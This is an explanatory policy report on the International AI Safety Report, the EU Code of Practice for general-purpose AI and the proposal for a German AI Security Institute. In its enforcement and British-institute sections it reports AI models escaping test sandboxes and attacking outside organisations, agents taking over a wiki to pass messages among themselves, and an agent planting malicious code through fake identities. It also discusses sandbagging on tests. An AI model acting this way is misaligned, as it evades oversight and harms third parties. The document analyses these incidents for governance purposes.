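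Bengio also disputes that the extreme risks are still speculative. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he said that several concerns had been purely theoretical until the past year, but that models had since shown early signs of deception and of recognising their situation. That is a good argument for studying these risks, but it does not settle how much space they should get compared with harms that are already common.

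The opposite criticism is that such a report is too cautious, and Bengio's own speeches are the best evidence for this. The February edition calls for no particular action on loss of control. Seven months later Bengio, its Chair, told the Security Council that it faced an unprecedented threat, and that companies admitted to catastrophic risks without offering convincing technical solutions. Some of the difference comes from the incidents in between, but the report's format also causes a delay. Writing on the January 2025 edition ended on 5 December 2024, and OpenAI published much stronger results for its model o3 before the report appeared. Bengio had to add a note asking readers to bear this in mind when reading the risk assessments.

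The reply is that caution makes the Safety Report useful to governments that disagree. China, India and the EU all have nominees on the panel, and they would be unlikely to endorse a call for a particular treaty or ban. A synthesis can state only what the research supports, and people can argue for more elsewhere, as Bengio does. The Key Updates shorten the delay but don't eliminate it.

### Reception in Germany

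The federal government appointed Antonio Krüger, the head of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), as Germany's nominee to the panel. Panel members are expected to promote the findings in their own countries, so he is the official link between the Safety Report and the government, a role KIRA does not have. Bernhard Schölkopf, a senior adviser on both full editions, is also from Germany, so Privitera and Fox are not the only German-based contributors (ELLIS Institute Tübingen, 2026).

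In DFKI's *AI Safety Report erscheint als Auftakt zum AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), Krüger praised the first full edition as a good and comprehensive overview. He saw the greatest danger in faulty systems that become part of everyday life and gradually influence society, which is quite different from the scenarios that worry Bengio most. He wanted Germany and Europe to invest more in safety technology and not rely on regulation alone.

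In DFKI's *2026 International AI Safety Report published* (February 2026), Krüger called for a German AI Safety Institute that would follow the risks and continuously advise the federal government, and complained that other major AI nations were a step ahead. He also said there was still no "airbag for AI", meaning a reliable way to protect people before major damage occurs. KIRA had sent ministries its own proposal for such an institute eleven months earlier. Krüger may have known of it, but the British example and the Safety Report could have led him to the same idea.

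Less is on record about what ministers thought of the Safety Report. When Germany set up its institute, Interior Minister Alexander Dobrindt stressed that AI must remain controllable, according to Invest in Berlin, and the agencies involved are increasingly examining the loss of control over powerful systems. Loss of control is one of the Safety Report's main subjects, but AI companies and foreign governments were also warning about it.

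## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The AI Act obliges providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it gives little detail on how. For example, it does not specify how many tests a company must run to check whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon, who should run them, or which result should stop a release. The legislators left these details to a code of practice. According to Lacourt of the European Audiovisual Observatory, Article 56 requires the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, to encourage and facilitate such a code.

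The Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 supplements binding duties, whereas Germany, France and Italy had proposed a code in 2023 to replace them. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act applies either way, and a provider that does not sign must show by other means that it complies, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. For signatories, the Commission promises to focus on whether they follow the Code, which spares them from devising their own method of compliance and defending it to the regulator. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. They do not get immunity, because the Code's objectives state that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

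The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter, which Privitera worked on, is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

### Four groups and three drafts

In July 2024 the AI Office invited companies, researchers, civil society groups and other experts to help draft the code, and opened a public consultation. The participants first met online on 30 September. They worked in four groups, listed in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Group 1 dealt with transparency and copyright, Group 2 with assessing systemic risks, Group 3 with technical ways of reducing them and Group 4 with governance, such as who inside a company is responsible for a risk.

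Independent chairs and vice-chairs led the groups and wrote the text. *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) reports 427 submissions to the consultation and gives the number of written responses to the first two drafts.

| Text | Published | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 354 written responses |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 336 written responses |
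| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | Comments until 30 March |
| Final Code | 10 July 2025 | Approval by the Commission and the member states' AI Board by 1 August |

Participants commented on each draft, often at short notice. Oliver and colleagues allowed two weeks for comments on the first draft. The working groups also met online, where participants could speak, question the chairs and answer their polls. Companies that build general-purpose models had separate workshops with the chairs, and the European Commission promised to share the minutes with everyone else. The chairs also presented their work to the AI Board and the European Parliament before rewriting the text.

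The drafting was supposed to end in May 2025, according to DLA Piper's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). It finished about ten weeks late, which left companies just over three weeks to study the final Code before their duties began on 2 August. More than 1,400 stakeholders had been involved, according to a closing message to participants published by the picture agencies' association CEPIC.

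### Privitera's role

Privitera was one of two vice-chairs of Working Group 3, on technical risk mitigation, which Bengio chaired. The other vice-chair was Nitarshan Rajkumar, a former British government adviser who had helped set up the UK's AI Safety Institute. Sharing4Good's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reproduces the biographies of the chairs and vice-chairs, including these three. Bengio and Privitera already knew each other from the International AI Safety Report, but the AI Office made the appointments. It selected people for their expertise, experience and independence, and tried to balance countries and genders.

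The chairs and vice-chairs decided which comments to adopt and how strict each measure should be, but they could not add duties to the AI Act or change which companies it covers. The participants had no vote on the final wording. The Commission and the AI Board decided whether the finished Code was adequate, and each company decided whether to sign it.

Privitera's own contribution is hard to identify because Groups 2, 3 and 4 combined their work into the Safety and Security chapter, whose title page lists three chairs and six vice-chairs but not who wrote what. Judging by his group's subject, he probably worked mostly on the commitments on safety measures and on protecting models against theft.

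KIRA has no publicly known submission to the drafting process. One could exist, because participants sent their comments through a closed platform and the German lobby register does not cover lobbying in Brussels, but it would have been awkward for Privitera to judge his own organisation's comments. The AI Office appointed him as an individual expert, so the Code belongs with his personal roles rather than KIRA's publications. KIRA may still have gained contacts and standing from its director's post.

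### From safety framework to risk tiers

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments. An imaginary model called Larch, which is unusually good at programming, can illustrate how they work. Its developer plans to release Larch on 1 October and notifies the Commission on 1 June that the model will fall under the rules on systemic risk.

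The developer first needs a safety framework, a document that describes how it assesses and reduces the risks of its models. It must finish the framework within four weeks of the notification, by 29 June, and then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. In the framework, the developer states when during training it will run quick tests, which abilities it considers dangerous, what protection each of them would call for, and when it expects to build a model more dangerous than any it has now. The developer must also name the people responsible for each task. One way to satisfy this rule is to have an executive who monitors the risks and does not also run research or product development. At least once a year, the developer checks whether the framework is still adequate and whether staff have followed it.

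Next, the developer identifies the risks. Four are compulsory for every model:

- helping people carry out attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or causing accidents with such materials
- loss of control over the model
- enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who take important decisions

The developer must then look for further systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. For each risk it finds, it writes scenarios. A scenario for Larch might describe a criminal gang with little technical skill using the model to break into a hospital's computer network.

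The next step is testing, and the chapter requires testers to get as much out of the model as a real attacker could. If Larch manages two of ten practice break-ins when simply asked, but six of ten with hacking tools and more time, the second result is the relevant one. Testers also have to guard against "sandbagging", when a model recognises a test and deliberately does badly. They need access to a version with as few safeguards as possible, because a refusal would otherwise look like an inability. They also need enough time, and the chapter describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests.

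The developer uses the results and other evidence, such as past incidents and expert interviews, to estimate how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. The estimate may be a number or a label such as "moderate". This flexibility is understandable when nobody can calculate the probability of an AI-assisted attack on a hospital, but it lets two companies describe the same evidence quite differently.

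To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the developer uses tiers that it has defined in the framework. For cyberattacks, Larch's developer might choose these:

1. The model saves an experienced hacker time.
2. The model enables a beginner to break into a small company's network.
3. The model breaks into a well-defended network without human help.

The tiers must be measurable and refer to what the model can do, and at least one must lie above the model's current level. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, offers companies a template framework. Under this template, a model that can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks autonomously falls into an unacceptable tier unless there are adequate safeguards.

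Larch reaches the second tier. The developer must also add a safety margin, because its tests may have missed something and attackers may find ways around the safeguards. If Larch came close to the third tier, the developer might have to treat it as if it had reached that tier. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* praises the tiers because a company must decide what would be unacceptable before it has a finished model that it wants to sell. But the company writes the tiers itself and can revise them later, although it must record each change and explain it to the AI Office.

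### Safeguards, outside tests and the model report

If a risk is unacceptable, the developer may not continue developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced the risk and repeated the assessment. For Larch, the developer could filter out requests for attack software, train the model to refuse them, and reserve the strongest version for security firms it has vetted. These measures must withstand deliberate attempts to get around them.

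The developer must also protect Larch against theft, since a thief could remove the safeguards. Its defences should at least withstand outsiders comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. They should also withstand insider threats, which the chapter defines to include AI models. The listed protections therefore include a sandbox, a closed environment that isolates a model from other systems. A model is exempt from the security rules if it is weaker than one anybody can already download, because stealing it would gain an attacker little.

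Before the release, outside evaluators who don't depend on the developer, financially or otherwise, must also test Larch. The developer has to give them suitable access, information and time. It can skip outside testing if Larch is no riskier than an earlier model that already counts as safe, or if it searches early and still finds no qualified evaluator. A public call that stays open for 20 business days would be an adequate search. The exception for failed searches could matter a good deal, because few organisations have the skills to test a leading model, and a developer that finds no evaluator only has to allow for the extra uncertainty.

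After the release, the developer must give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It must not retaliate against them for their findings if they follow the rules, and it normally must not delay publication by more than 30 business days.

All this goes into a model report, which is due when Larch goes on sale. In it, the developer must explain why the risks are acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold. The report also contains the test results, any available reports from outside evaluators, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that the AI Office can form its own impression. The public gets a summary at most. The developer has to update the report when the explanation no longer holds, and usually every six months if Larch remains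 one of its most capable models.

The AI Office does not have to approve the release. If it believes the developer is acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter interim report first and wait another 15 business days for the full version. Larch could then be on the market for three weeks before the AI Office saw the complete evidence.

### When something goes wrong

A developer has to report a serious incident to the AI Office within a fixed time of learning that its model was involved.

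| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out of secure storage | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

Suppose the gang from the scenario uses Larch to break into a hospital network, and the developer finds out on 3 December. The developer must report the incident by 8 December, or by 5 December if the attack also irreversibly disrupted the hospital's operations. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes the template that the Commission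 has published for these reports.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter goes far beyond what the industry was already doing. That seems right for the outside tests and the reporting deadlines, but is less clear for the tiers, since several leading developers had already published similar frameworks.

### What the drafts changed

The list of compulsory risks became shorter after the first draft, which had six: cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control, manipulation, the use of AI to automate AI research, and large-scale discrimination. The final chapter treats automated AI research as one possible route to a loss of control. The third draft made it optional for companies to consider discrimination. The final text partly reverses this, because companies looking for further risks must now draw on a list of examples that includes discrimination, privacy and child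 sexual abuse material. They still decide whether any of these is a systemic risk of their model.

The drafters also simplified the structure. The third draft had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk and the final chapter has ten, though much of the difference comes from merging commitments. The third draft dropped the key performance indicators, which were meant to show how well a company was carrying out its commitments.

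The third draft of the Code called for outside evaluators to assess systemic risks, with model tests as one part of that work. The final version requires outside evaluators only for the tests, so the company judges what the results mean for the overall risk. The final version kept the requirement for outside tests before release, although the Act does not require that outsiders do them.

### Too broad, too weak

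Companies complained that the Code went too far. In its response to the first draft, ACT (2024), a trade association for smaller technology firms, supported a risk-based approach but asked for clearer rules, lighter burdens for small companies and templates. ACT got some of what it asked for. Small companies may submit less detailed model reports and ask the AI Office for help, and the transparency chapter includes a standard form.

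Meta's objection was more fundamental. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The outside tests are the best example of the Code going beyond the Act, which lets a provider rely on internal testing. But the Code describes only one way to comply, and a company can use another if it convinces the AI Office that its approach meets the Act's requirements.

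In a joint statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the nine chairs and vice-chairs of the Safety and Security chapter, including Privitera, said they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that the Act's compute threshold could soon cover hundreds of models, and wanted the Commission to raise the threshold, add other criteria or make it easier for companies to contest their classification. This fits KIRA's 2023 position that strict rules should apply only to the strongest models. It also protects the drafters' own work, because the chapter would be hard to defend if it applied to a hundred mid-sized firms.

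Civil society groups made the opposite complaint. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor lobbying, argued in April 2025 that the big developers had used privileged access to weaken the text. The providers did have separate workshops. The European Commission said that all participants would see the minutes, and that the chairs planned extra sessions for civil society and for businesses that build on the models. Companies have to carry out the testing rules, so there is good reason to ask them whether a rule is workable. But reading the minutes is a poor substitute for attending, and a group with two employees cannot answer a long draft in two weeks as thoroughly as Google can.

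It is harder to establish whether the workshops changed the outcome. Successful lobbying would explain the loss of the indicators and the narrower role for outside evaluators, but the companies clearly did not get everything they wanted, because the code also requires outside tests and bans retaliation against researchers.

Rights groups objected mainly to the list of risks. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American organisation that took part in three of the working groups, wrote that the third draft moved away from the Act's spirit of transparency and its protection of fundamental rights. It also objected that providers would have to publish little more than their contact details. Samwald and colleagues reply that under the Act's definition, a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities. A simple program can discriminate against job applicants, so on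 this reading discrimination is usually a matter for other parts of the law.

That reading of the definition is defensible but not conclusive, because the definition also mentions harm to fundamental rights. A very capable model that thousands of employers use could spread one bias much further than a simple program could. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) points out that fundamental rights remain among the types of risk that signatories must examine. The Commission now names threats to fundamental rights alongside the chapter's four compulsory risks when it describes what the most advanced providers must address.

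The chairs called the Code the best framework of its kind in the world but did not regard it as sufficient, and they acknowledged difficult trade-offs and legal constraints. In the same statement they asked for a reporting channel for whistleblowers, a team to follow developments at the frontier of AI, and regular updates, for example every two years. They also wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people.

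### Who signed

The Commission named 26 companies as first signatories on 1 August 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's refusal.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and has to show in other ways that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. The big Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by early 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

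By September 2026, the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 21 full signatories plus xAI. Some names from an earlier version, such as Accexible, no longer appeared. These losses matter little for the Safety and Security chapter, because most leading American developers remain on the list. The absence of Meta and the Chinese companies matters more, because they are important suppliers of models that anyone can download. Once such a model is released, its developer cannot withdraw it or control who removes its safeguards.

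### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but for a year the AI Office could not penalise breaches. It instead held "technical compliance dialogues" with companies about how they were applying the rules, as *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* reported. The AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three powers that build on one another. The AI Office can demand documents, then evaluate a model itself, and finally require changes, up to withdrawing the model from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

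In line with one of the chairs' wishes, the Commission has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), although nothing shows that the chairs' statement prompted it. The Commission fell well short of their wishes on staff. The unit responsible for the new powers had 36 people when those powers took effect, The Next Web reported. A panel of 60 independent scientists advises the unit but does not replace inspectors.

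The first serious cases had already occurred. In July, OpenAI's models had escaped from their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. These incidents happened even though both companies had signed the Safety and Security chapter, which provides for sandboxes and requires signatories to assess the risks of cyberattacks and loss of control.

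By 1 August the Commission was in talks with both companies, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, announced this in Dublin in October. The requests concerned security, external evaluation and monitoring of model use, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites a Euronews report. The chapter has detailed rules on all three subjects, so the AI Office can use it as a list of what a signatory should be able to produce.

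A third case concerns the reporting deadlines. OpenAI's agents had taken over a disused German wiki in the spring and used it to send each other messages. In September the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report, but its spokesperson would not say when it had arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. If the takeover counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI had five days to report it after learning that its model was involved, so a report months after the event is not necessarily late. The spokesperson said such reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to describe the planned measures precisely.

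Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the July incidents, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both running tests. The chapter is broader, because signatories promise to manage risks throughout a model's life, including its development. But the Code is voluntary, and the Commission can fine companies only for breaching the Act. The two companies may therefore have broken their commitments under the Code without breaking the law. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that OpenAI did have to report the Hugging Face incident, but that companies might not have to report similar incidents in future.

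Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies. They could begin in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, which would get around the exemption. Officially, the Commission has only asked for information and is still studying the replies.

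So far the AI Office has mainly gathered information on the subjects the chapter covers, and it has not yet established that either company broke the rules. The investigations would test how far the exemption extends. If the exemption covers everything a developer does before release, the AI Office could not enforce the chapter's rules on sandboxes during the kind of test from which OpenAI's models escaped.

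## The proposal for a German AI Security Institute

The AI Office enforces the AI Act but has no mandate for national security, which the EU leaves to its member states. If a new model could help a hostile intelligence service break into German power stations, the federal government would have to judge the danger itself. KIRA has argued since 2024 that the government lacks the expertise to do so.

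In October 2024 Privitera and Leicht wrote that other countries were quickly setting up AI security authorities, recruiting top technical talent and convening committees of experts from industry and science. They complained that Germany showed far too little of this determination, although it would soon have to implement the AI Act. Their headline called for "bundled expertise", which could mean anything from a coordinating committee to a new agency, but by March 2025 KIRA had a specific design.

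### Three tasks and no powers

Fox and Leicht (2025) presented the design in *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht* ("Why Germany needs an AI Security Institute"), published in the trade newsletter Tagesspiegel Background on 17 March 2025. KIRA sent the article to the government as its own statement the same day, so it represents the organisation's position as well as Fox and Leicht's.

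They wanted to limit the institute to three tasks:

- recognising new trends in AI early and working out what they mean for policy
- advising the government on AI and national security
- technical research on AI-enabled threats to national security

If a developer announced a model that was very good at finding security holes in software, the institute's researchers would test how good it really was and estimate when criminals could download something similar. Its advisers would then tell the Chancellery how much time hospitals and power companies have to repair their systems.

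Fox and Leicht ruled out having the institute study the social effects of AI in general or write new rules alongside the AI Act. On safety standards, it would do only technical research, to avoid duplicating the work of standards bodies. They left market supervision to the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), the telecommunications and energy regulator, which was also due to take on supervision under the AI Act.

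The lack of powers was deliberate. A company that shows an unreleased model to a regulator must expect the regulator to use what it finds. Fox and Leicht argued that a purely advisory body could more easily build the trust needed for cooperation on security.

But such a body sees only what companies choose to show it. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, points out that an institute may hesitate to criticise a company if it needs access to that company's next model. Companies can also advertise that a government tested their product and not disclose what the testers found. He wants Germany to specify in advance which authority can demand a correction after a serious finding and when the public should hear about it. Fox and Leicht divide the work between the institute and the regulators but do not explain how one would pass a warning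 to the other.

They also argued that the United States and China were both betting that AI would become central to their economies and armed forces, and that Germany could not count on a place in American plans. As evidence, they cited a report from the Hoover Institution, a conservative American think tank, that proposed a coalition of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. One think tank's proposal is weak evidence of American policy, but the concern is reasonable. Germany would depend on allies' willingness to share what their institutes discover, and it would need people who can assess those findings.

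### A company, its pay and its secrets

KIRA proposed that the institute be a limited company (GmbH) owned entirely by the federal government, following the example of SPRIND, the Federal Agency for Disruptive Innovation, which funds risky inventions. SPRIND is also a GmbH and can act faster than a ministry or a university. Fox and Leicht wanted the institute to have the same start-up character because it would have to react to new AI models within weeks and compete with AI companies for staff.

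However, the GmbH form alone does not solve the recruitment problem. Germany's *Besserstellungsverbot* (ban on better treatment) prevents bodies that depend on federal funding from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees, and this normally includes GmbHs. In its register entry, Lobbyregister's *Kira* (2026), KIRA therefore asks for an exemption, which the March 2025 article does not mention.

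SPRIND shows how an exemption can work. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) explains that a special law of 2023 lets SPRIND decide to pay more when it has compelling reasons, so it can make a binding offer during the interview stage without asking a ministry. The same law lets SPRIND carry over 30% of its annual federal funding into later years, which would help an institute whose need for compute changes with every new model. Because the law is specific to SPRIND, the Bundestag would have to grant both freedoms to a new institute separately.

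Pay also affects relations with AI companies. According to Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026), developers voluntarily give the British institute access to unreleased models because they benefit from its competence. An institute would have little to offer in return if it could not hire people who understand the models as well as their developers do. However, Bitkom expects the mission and the quality of the research to attract more people than the salaries.

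KIRA's other request in the register is for the institute to get access to classified material "perspektivisch" (at a later stage). The entry gives no reasons, but the institute's tasks make them fairly clear. To advise on a cyberattack, it may need to know what the intelligence services know about the attacker. Foreign partners and AI companies will also be more willing to describe a dangerous ability in detail if the institute can lawfully keep the information secret.

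Access to classified documents makes recruitment more difficult, because staff who handle them need security clearance. Vetting takes time and can be harder for people who have lived abroad, as many of the best AI researchers have. This may be why KIRA wants the pay exemption from the start and the access later.

The proposed budget was about €60 million a year, the amount Britain then expected to spend on its institute. The British institute now receives £66 million a year, according to Pralle and colleagues, which Bitkom converts to more than €76 million. Its staff has grown from just over 100 when Fox and Leicht wrote to more than 250 today. At the current British cost of roughly €300,000 per employee, including computers and all other expenses, KIRA's €60 million would pay for about 200 people.

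### Germany and Italy outside the network

Fox and Leicht also appealed to national pride. In May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a statement at a summit in Seoul supporting state-backed AI safety institutes. An international network of such institutes first met that November. Fox and Leicht wrote that Germany and Italy were the only signatories that did not belong to the network.

This is correct. The other eight countries that signed were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. All eight joined the network, as did the EU and Kenya, which had not signed.

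But Germany was indirectly represented in the network through the EU AI Office, although Fox and Leicht note that a regulator has an awkward position among mostly advisory bodies. Countries could also join without an institute. Australia was a founding member and announced its own institute only a year later. Germany could probably have sent officials from an existing agency, so its absence is stronger evidence of how little the government cared than of the need for a new organisation.

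The statement also contained no promise to found an institute. Pralle and colleagues describe it as a commitment to support the development of such institutes and the links between them. Fox and Leicht put it a little more strongly, writing that Germany had recommended that states set up their own.

The argument for a German institute has since grown stronger. By June 2026, Bitkom counted nine countries with one, namely all eight other signatories that had joined the network, plus China. Germany, Europe's largest economy, was then an outlier even by the looser standard of having any such body.

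### What the British institute produces

Britain set up the first such institute, the AI Safety Institute, in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. According to Bitkom, it recruited leading researchers and specialists from AI companies within its first eleven weeks, and the Prime Minister at the time helped persuade them to join. Fox and Leicht credit the institute with helping to make Britain the third most important power in AI policy after the US and China. This claim is hard to verify, and Britain had other advantages, including Google DeepMind's headquarters in London.

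Wählisch recounts a test from July 2026 that illustrates the institute's value. The institute was evaluating AI agents and had deliberately given them internet access. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a real software project on GitHub, and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The institute's own team discovered this, made it public and set out to change its testing practices.

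A ministry that wants to let an AI agent work in its network now has a documented case of an agent deceiving a stranger without permission, which is a good reason to restrict what its own agent can access. A company might have discovered the same thing but would have had less reason to publish it.

The episode also exposes a gap in KIRA's proposal, which does not discuss the dangers of testing. The British institute admitted that nobody had been actively monitoring the agent. Wählisch concludes that a German institute will need strict limits on internet access, constant monitoring and an independent review of serious incidents.

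The release in spring 2026 of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find security holes in operating systems, gave Germany a reason to spend €60 million a year on producing its own reports, even though it can read the British ones for free. *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?*, from CERTAIN, a research centre on trustworthy AI, notes that the British institute was the only government body outside the US to take part in the release. The German government had no access at first, according to Newswav's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*. Fox and Leicht had warned about this dependence a year earlier. A German institute might not have been let in either, because Anthropic chose whom to invite and the British had spent three years earning their reputation.

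### Other ways to build the expertise

The obvious alternative was to enlarge the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), Germany's cybersecurity agency, which had led the government's work on AI security until then. Its teams study particular systems, such as software that recognises traffic signs, and general methods, such as neural networks. It also holds a yearly workshop on how to audit AI with the TÜV inspection association and a Fraunhofer institute. The draft federal budget for 2027 raises one of the BSI's main spending items by €58.4 million to €153.7 million, according to Bitkom's *Der Bundeshaushalt 2027 aus Sicht der digitalen Wirtschaft* (2026). Bitkom attributes the increase, which is nearly as large as the annual budget KIRA proposed for the institute, to the agency's growing duties.

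A government that worries mainly about AI-assisted hacking could reasonably leave the job with the BSI. The agency is less suited to research on biological weapons or loss of control. It is also bound to civil service pay, and because it has enforcement powers in information security, a developer might be wary of confiding in it.

The same objection applies more strongly to the Federal Network Agency. The German law implementing the AI Act makes the agency the Act's central authority, as Bitkom's *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026) reported in June. Pralle and colleagues write that the agency can ask the European Commission to use its powers against the provider of a general-purpose model. A provider might therefore fear that information it volunteered in confidence would reach the Commission and become grounds for an investigation.

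Relying on the EU AI Office would avoid much duplication. The office already evaluates the same models, can compel companies to hand over documents, and competes for the same few specialists as every national institute. But the AI Act defines systemic risk by its effects on the EU market as a whole. A weakness that affects only German waterworks might not concern the AI Office, and the federal government could not order it to investigate. A German institute and the AI Office would complement each other if they shared general findings, but Germany would waste money if both ran the same tests on the same model.

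Germany also has plenty of researchers. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) already has an Institute for AI Safety and Security. DLR's *The Institute for AI Safety and Security* lists fields such as robust AI for industry and secure data exchange, which are engineering research rather than advice to the Chancellery on the latest American model. DFKI, a research centre, and CISPA, an information security centre in Saarbrücken, are closer to the subject.

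Scientists from these two centres, Oxford and Freiburg developed a rival concept for a German institute, called DAISI. It would link the BSI, the Federal Network Agency, science and industry in one network. Kevin Baum of DFKI, one of its developers, warned against building another centre and adding to the fragmentation. That is a fair criticism of KIRA's plan, since Privitera and Leicht had themselves called for consolidation and a new federal company would be one more organisation. KIRA could answer that a network has no team of its own to assign to an urgent question, and that each member would keep its existing pay rules and priorities.

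The two camps also disagree about what the institute should cover. Researchers at DFKI want it to include privacy, ethics, human oversight and the use of AI in areas such as employment, healthcare and policing, according to Wählisch. KIRA would leave all this to others. A narrow remit makes it easier to hire specialists and to tell when the institute has failed. But the state would learn much less about software that already decides who gets a bank loan than about possible attacks on banks.

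### Who else asked for an institute

KIRA was an early advocate of a German institute, but the idea was already circulating among German scientists. Fox and Leicht cite an open letter, published shortly before KIRA's paper, in which well-known German AI researchers called for such an institute. The signatories observed that a "second wave" of these bodies was forming abroad while Germany still had no joint and coordinated approach. KIRA mainly added the legal form, the budget and the strict focus on national security.

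Antonio Krüger, the head of DFKI, made his own call for an institute in February 2026, and business joined after the release of Mythos. Bitkom had opposed KIRA's view of the AI Act in 2023, but its June 2026 paper closely resembles KIRA's plan. Bitkom proposes a federal GmbH without regulatory powers, with an exemption from the pay rule and, in the medium term, access to classified material. It proposes more funding than KIRA, at least €100 million for the first two years and €75 million a year after that, to be released only as the institute succeeds in hiring top people.

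Bitkom may have borrowed from KIRA. KIRA could also have taken some ideas from Bitkom, because the pay exemption and the classified material appear in KIRA's entry of 30 June 2026 but not in its paper of the year before. Or both may have looked at SPRIND and the British institute and drawn the same conclusions.

The KI Bundesverband registered its demand on 29 June, three weeks after the government's decision. Lobbyregister's *Schaffung eines AI Safety Institut* (2026) shows that the association was mainly concerned about AI-assisted cyberattacks and wanted Germany and Europe to build their own defensive systems. OpenAI registered its support for an institute on 5 August and offered its experience from abroad (Lobbyregister, *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts*, 2026). This suggests that KIRA was right to expect developers to cooperate with an advisory body, though a sceptic would reply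 that a company has little to fear from an institute that cannot give it orders.

### What the government decided

The Chancellery, the Foreign Office and the digital and economics ministries received KIRA's paper in March 2025. Germany had elected a new Bundestag three weeks earlier, so the ministers who received it were about to leave office. But Fox and Leicht addressed their demands to the next government, whose programme the parties were then negotiating. The Interior Ministry, which oversees the BSI and later helped to set up the institute, was not among the recipients.

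Nearly fifteen months later, on 8 June 2026, the National Security Council resolved to create a German institute. The council, which brings together the government's knowledge on security matters, is chaired by the Chancellor, according to the Bundesregierung's *Germany gets a National Security Council*. Wählisch links the wider public interest to a debate about whether attackers could use Mythos against Germany's financial system. The council was similarly concerned mainly with how advanced models affect cybersecurity in Germany, according to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*. Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) mentions a further task that KIRA had not proposed, the review of laws for emergencies.

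The institute opened on 31 August in Berlin. The digital and interior ministries set it up jointly as a "virtual" institute, with no separate organisation for now. Its core is in two existing agencies, the BSI for cybersecurity and the Federal Network Agency for safety more broadly. Invest in Berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026) calls it a "think and do tank" and reports that it is in contact with its French and British counterparts and the AI Office. France also built its institute from existing organisations, using four of them, without creating a new legal entity.

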